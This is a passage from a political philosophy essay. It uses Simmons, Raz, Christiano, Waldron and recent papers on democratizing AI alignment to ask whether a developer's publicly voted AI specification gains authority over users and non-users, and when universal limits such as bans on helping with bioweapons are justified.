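Simmons reaches a similar conclusion more cautiously. He thinks a decent state would have authority if all its citizens had freely consented, but that consent, fair play and the other proposed grounds fail for most people in existing states, partly because of his conditions on silence and on accepting benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Wolff's duty not to let others rule us with Simmons's right not to be bound, which people can give up by consenting. This makes Simmons's version easier to combine with ordinary promises and contracts. His conclusion is also open to revision, because someone could still find a ground that works.

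Even so, Simmons thinks some states deserve support. In *Justification and Legitimacy*, Simmons (1999) explains this by separating two ways of judging a state. We justify a kind of state to people who say we should not have it at all by showing that it is morally acceptable and better than any workable alternative without a state. Legitimacy depends on a state's relationship with each person. Simmons uses "legitimacy" in a strong sense that includes authority, so a legitimate state has the exclusive right to impose duties on a person, to have her fulfil them and to use force if she does not. It gets this right from its history with her, above all from her consent, so a state can be legitimate towards her and not towards her neighbour.

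He compares the state to a business. An insurance company might be efficient, honest and generous to charity, and we might all be glad that it exists. It would still have no right to enrol a stranger and send her the bill. Likewise, a developer might show that its specification produces a safer system than any rival's. That would be an equally good justification for offering the system to the public whether 800 people had approved the specification or none had. But it would not give the developer any right over anyone who wants nothing to do with the system.

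People can therefore have good reasons to follow laws that have no authority over them. For example, driving on the same side of the road as everyone else protects other drivers, regardless of who chose that side. Simmons also thinks we should not undermine a just institution and usually have some reason to help it, but he doesn't count declining to take part as undermining it. He concludes that a state or business has no right to force unwilling people to take part, even if it would collapse without them. This is hard to accept for Klosko's threatened territory, where everyone might die if too few people served in the army, though it is much easier to accept for a chatbot that can't keep enough users.

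Popularity does not make a state legitimate in Simmons's sense either. Many social scientists, following Max Weber, call a government legitimate if its people believe it is. Simmons objects that a government could then acquire the right to rule by indoctrinating its people. The objection applies with some force to an AI company whose product talks to a billion people every day. If the product praised its own specification and public approval rose as a result, the company would have changed people's attitudes without acquiring any right over them.

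### A natural duty to support just institutions

One reply to the anarchists builds on Rawls's claim that people have a natural duty to support just institutions and to comply with those that apply to them. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron developed the idea using Kant's argument that people who can't avoid living side by side must leave the state of nature and accept common laws. Two farmers who share a river, for example, may honestly disagree about how much water each can take. If each acts on her own view, the stronger farmer will impose hers. They need a common rule with each other more than they need one with farmers on another continent.

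Simmons's main objection is that a duty to support justice does not tie anyone to a particular state. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a person may have a duty to help protect human rights, but Amnesty International can't demand membership fees from her for that reason, because she has not joined and could help in other ways. Defenders of the natural duty reply that a state, unlike Amnesty, settles who owns what, so a person who ignores her country's property laws treats her neighbours unjustly even if she sends generous donations abroad.

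Simmons answers with a case of annexation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia describes. Suppose one just democracy takes over another by force and gives its new subjects full citizenship. If people owe obedience to whatever just institutions apply to them, these people would immediately owe obedience to the invader. A defender could say that the invasion was unjust, but would then be accepting Simmons's claim that the state's history with its subjects matters.

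For Rawls, a vote by some people does not create the duty, so the 800 approvals would matter only if they helped to show that the specification was just. Voting matters more to Waldron, who thinks that when people need a single rule and disagree about it, majority rule is fair because it gives neither side's opinions extra weight. But this argument supports counting the opinions of everyone who needs the rule, and the developer counted those of 1,000 people. Most of a specification is also very unlike the farmers' river, since it can vary from user to user.

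### Raz on authority as a service

Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, argues that authority is justified when it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Under his normal justification thesis, a person has authority over someone who would probably act better on her own reasons by following that person's directives than by judging each case herself. For example, people already have reason to contribute a fair share to public services but would have great difficulty working out their shares separately, so a good tax authority does it for them.

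On this account, a directive replaces some of a person's own reasons instead of being added to them. Suppose a patient gets 90 out of 100 decisions about combining medicines right by herself, and would get 98 right by following an AI system's instructions. On Raz's view, she should normally follow the instructions even when she doubts one, and so sometimes follow a wrong one, because she would lose much of the benefit if she followed only those she agreed with. Heidi Hurd, another legal philosopher, objects that it can't be rational to ignore the facts of a particular case. Raz replies that people can make exceptions for clear mistakes, such as an instruction to take a hundred times the usual dose, without reconsidering every instruction.

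This kind of authority depends on the person and the subject. A pharmacist who gets 99 decisions right without help has no reason to defer to the system, and the patient has no reason to defer to it about whom to marry. Even if the system had authority over medicines, it would not necessarily have any over politics.

A ratifying vote plays almost no part in Raz's theory. The patient should follow the instructions because they are accurate, and they would be no more accurate if all 1,000 voters had approved the specification. A vote could help only indirectly, for instance by leading enough people to follow a rule that works only if most of them do.

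An anarchist can agree that the patient would be foolish to ignore such a good adviser and still deny that the adviser has a right to her obedience. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that Raz's account doesn't establish that people owe their obedience to the state, only that they sometimes have a duty to follow its commands. Raz and Simmons may therefore disagree less than they seem to, but Raz still thinks the patient's duty can come from the quality of the directives, while Simmons thinks a duty to obey a particular person requires a relationship with that person.

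### Christiano on treating people as equals

Thomas Christiano, a philosopher of democracy, argues that even people who sincerely want justice will disagree about what it requires, because they differ in talents and backgrounds, tend to favour their own interests, and make mistakes. Yet they have to share one system of property, courts and schools. If one person imposes her view, she treats her judgement as worth more than everybody else's. A democratic vote treats people as equals in a way they can all see, even when they disagree about whether the outcome is just.

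On this view, an outvoted citizen has a duty to accept the result because defying it would mean claiming more than an equal say. She doesn't have to believe that the majority was right or that she consented. But Christiano holds that a majority that took away some people's basic rights could not appeal to equality to demand their obedience, because it would no longer be treating them as equals.

The vote is essential to Christiano's argument, which makes it the most promising one for the developer. But he also requires that everyone subject to the decision have a vote, directly or through elected representatives, and a robustly equal opportunity to influence the discussion. The developer chose the question and wrote the only available answer, and the user who wasn't asked had no representative she could remove. A law on AI passed by a democratic parliament would fit the argument much better,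 at least for that parliament's own citizens.

An anarchist can reply that even if equality determines how we should decide things together, it doesn't show that we have to. Two neighbours who disagree about religion show each other equal respect by worshipping separately, without holding a vote. Wolff adds that under majority rule, the same people can lose every time. If the same 20 percent are outvoted on ten rules, they get none of the rules they wanted. If the group drew lots in proportion to the votes, they would get about two. Wolff thinks lots come closer than majority rule to giving people an equal chance, but he rejects them too because they also make people submit to laws they oppose.

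### Coercion by an aligned AI system

The state commands people, whereas most AI systems help them or refuse to. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, therefore think that the values of an AI system raise a question about coercion more than about authority. A self-driving car that won't go above a certain speed makes the journey slower without ordering the passenger to slow down, and a shopping assistant can refuse to buy meat without telling the customer to become a vegetarian. Steingrüber and Baum regard the people who chose the system's values as the possible coercers and the system as their means, much as an abusive person can control a partner by limiting what she can do with her bank account.

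Their paper compares an "epistocratic" approach, which leaves the choice of those values to moral experts or theories, with a democratic approach, which leaves it to the people affected. If we knew which values were correct, we could justify a restriction by showing that it followed from them. But reasonable people disagree about ethics, and about whether ethical questions have a single right answer and how we could find it. An AI system also has to weigh law and politeness, which adds more disagreements. A democratic process is supposed to provide a political justification instead, so that people can accept a restriction because they had a say in it.

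Steingrüber and Baum argue that supporters of the democratic approach must establish four claims to defend it as a way of preventing illegitimate coercion.

**An AI system's values can coerce its users.** Steingrüber and Baum think this depends on whether users have alternatives. A customer whose assistant won't buy meat can use another assistant or go to the butcher, so the assistant coerces her no more than a vegan supermarket does. If that assistant were the only practical way to shop, it could coerce her. This is a broad notion of coercion because it requires no threat or force. Their examples mostly concern users. Non-users don't want the system to do anything for them, so a choice of assistants doesn't help them with problems such as getting an insurance claim paid.

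**The coercion would be unjustified.** Coercion normally needs a justification, and uncertainty about values seems to remove the obvious one. But if we are so uncertain about ethics, it is odd to be sure that coercion is wrong. Steingrüber and Baum suggest that we may be more certain about some moral claims than others, and they point out that some decision rules are designed for moral uncertainty. Under one such rule, we weigh each moral view by how likely it is to be right. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 70 percent chance that refusing to buy meat does 10 units of good and a 30 percent chance that it does 30 units of harm. The expected value of refusing is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30, or −2, so under this rule the system should buy the meat even though the developer thinks refusing is probably right. An anarchist could answer that such a rule helps the developer choose well but doesn't show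 that the developer may choose for others.

Steingrüber and Baum raise two problems for the claim that a democratic process can justify the coercion. The first is the bootstrapping problem that Beltoft and colleagues also describe. Any democratic procedure assumes values such as equal votes and inclusive discussion, which some of those affected may reasonably reject. The second is that people who disagree deeply may agree on very little. A text that everyone accepted might forbid help with mass murder but leave open nearly everything users ask about. If the developer adds enough rules to make the system usable, those rules go beyond what people agreed to, and the coercion may again be illegitimate.

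Experts might be able to prevent the coercion by making sure that people always have several AI systems with different values to choose from. This doesn't require a vote. Experts might also defend their choices with a rule for moral uncertainty like the one above.

None of these problems is decisive, and Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining expert judgement with public participation, and protecting people against monopolies and against systems that all have the same values. Experts might decide some kinds of cases and the public others, or the public might list the considerations that matter and experts add any it had missed. This is sensible advice about making good decisions, but the third claim matters most for the 800 approvals. The political justification came from giving everyone affected a say, and a vote by 1,000 people does not do that, even without the problems of bootstrapping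 and minimal agreement.

### Whether more participation is the answer

Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, examine three methods of giving an AI system values: collecting large numbers of moral judgements from the public, training the system on people's ratings of its answers, and training it on a written constitution. They argue that none of these gives people who reasonably disagree a good reason to accept the system's controversial decisions, because none shows that the decisions are probably right or makes them politically legitimate.

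Steingrüber and Baum reply that this criticism confuses two problems. The three methods are ways of getting values into a system, but they don't determine whose values those should be. Either experts or an elected assembly could write a constitution or choose the examples for people to rate. The distinction is useful because training on ratings from many people isn't enough to make a system's values democratic. But it doesn't fully answer Schuster and Kilov. A woman who believes that life begins at conception still needs a reason to accept a decision that assumes otherwise, whichever method put that assumption into the system. If the developer offers a vote as the reason, it has to explain why that vote should count as a reason for her.

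Johannes Himmelreich's *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023) objects to involving more of the public in more decisions about AI. He argues that AI development does not by itself create the demand for legitimacy that democratic participation is meant to meet, and that much of this participation would duplicate what existing institutions do. He adds that participation uses a lot of resources, which can create new injustices, and that the public can also overlook moral problems. He would rather improve the democratic quality of the government bodies that carry out and administer collective decisions.

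Neither Himmelreich nor Simmons would be persuaded by the 800 approvals, but for different reasons. Himmelreich would prefer to rely on accountable public institutions. Simmons would question the authority of those institutions as well as the developer's, since a regulator can be useful, fair and democratically controlled and still lack authority over people who never accepted it. Someone who sides with Himmelreich will want a better regulator, and an anarchist will also want to know how little power that regulator needs.

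### What an anarchist could accept

Simmons holds that a state may demand from unwilling people only what one person could demand from another if there were no state. This test applies as easily to companies as to states. For example, anybody may demand that a neighbour not prepare a deadly virus in her kitchen, but not that she stop writing satirical poems about her employer.

By this test, a developer should defend all its rules by their content, the way it can defend the ban on helping to make biological weapons. It should also be ready to drop a rule if the reason for it turns out to be bad, however popular the rule is.

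The test also favours a short list of limits that every system shares. These would cover serious harm to other people, which nobody has a right to cause, while users and the groups they choose to join would decide everything else. A religious school could add stricter rules for its own classrooms if all its members agreed, which would be close to Wolff's unanimous democracy. A new pupil's parents would have to agree as well, and the school could not extend its rules to the town library.

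Many people would still face decisions that others make with an AI system, so they would need ways to refuse. Like Stark, Simmons objects when philosophers describe a just society as nearly voluntary, and he adds that few of them show any interest in making it more voluntary. He suggests different classes of citizenship, practical help for people who want to emigrate, better information and a more formal choice about membership. The equivalent for the non-user would be the choice of a human assessor at a fair price. If human assessment cost her insurer £15 a year more, it could charge her the £15, but not £500 to put her off.

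Several systems with different values would protect users better than one system with a very popular specification. If a second system suited three quarters of the roughly 200 million users who would probably reject the approved text, only 50 million would still lack a system whose values they accepted, and a third system might reduce that number further. This works only if the systems' values differ. Smaller systems may also be less capable, and a person is not very free to switch if it means accepting much worse medical advice.

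### Dangers that need one rule for everyone

Variety has a drawback. A murderer needs only one system to help him, so the danger to the public depends on the most permissive one. Suppose 20 capable systems are available, and each has a 95 percent chance of refusing to help a particular murderer make a biological weapon. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. The people he kills may never have used any AI system, so they could not have protected themselves by choosing a stricter one.

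An anarchist can accept a universal ban in such a case. We don't need a man's consent to stop him from storing explosives next to a school, nor do we need to show that he has a duty to obey us. In the same way, a government could force every developer to prevent this kind of help because of the danger to others. On this argument, the ban would be justified in Simmons's sense even if the government had no general authority over the developers.

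It is harder to say exactly where the ban should begin. Many facts about viruses are useful to both doctors and murderers, and competent biologists will disagree about which ones a system should withhold. If each developer draws its own line, the most permissive line will in effect apply to everyone. This problem resembles the farmers' river much more than a dispute about tone does, and Waldron and Christiano's argument is strongest here. People need one answer, no answer is obviously right, and a fair public procedure is a better way to choose one than leaving the choice to the least careful company.

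Raz's argument is also strong here. If 100,000 biologists each bypassed the limit once because they judged it safe, and such judgments were wrong only once in 1,000 times, we could expect about 100 dangerous mistakes. Even an excellent biologist has reason to keep to the common limit when she thinks it is too strict, because a general practice of making private exceptions would be dangerous.

Wolff could compare her to his passenger on the sinking ship, who follows the captain's orders because of what would happen if people ignored them. She would behave almost exactly as Raz or Christiano would want, but she would keep asking whether the danger was still there and whether the rule was broader than necessary. A developer that took these questions seriously would give her a quick way to show that her research was safe, publish its evidence for the limit, and relax the limit if vaccines or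 better detection made it unnecessary.
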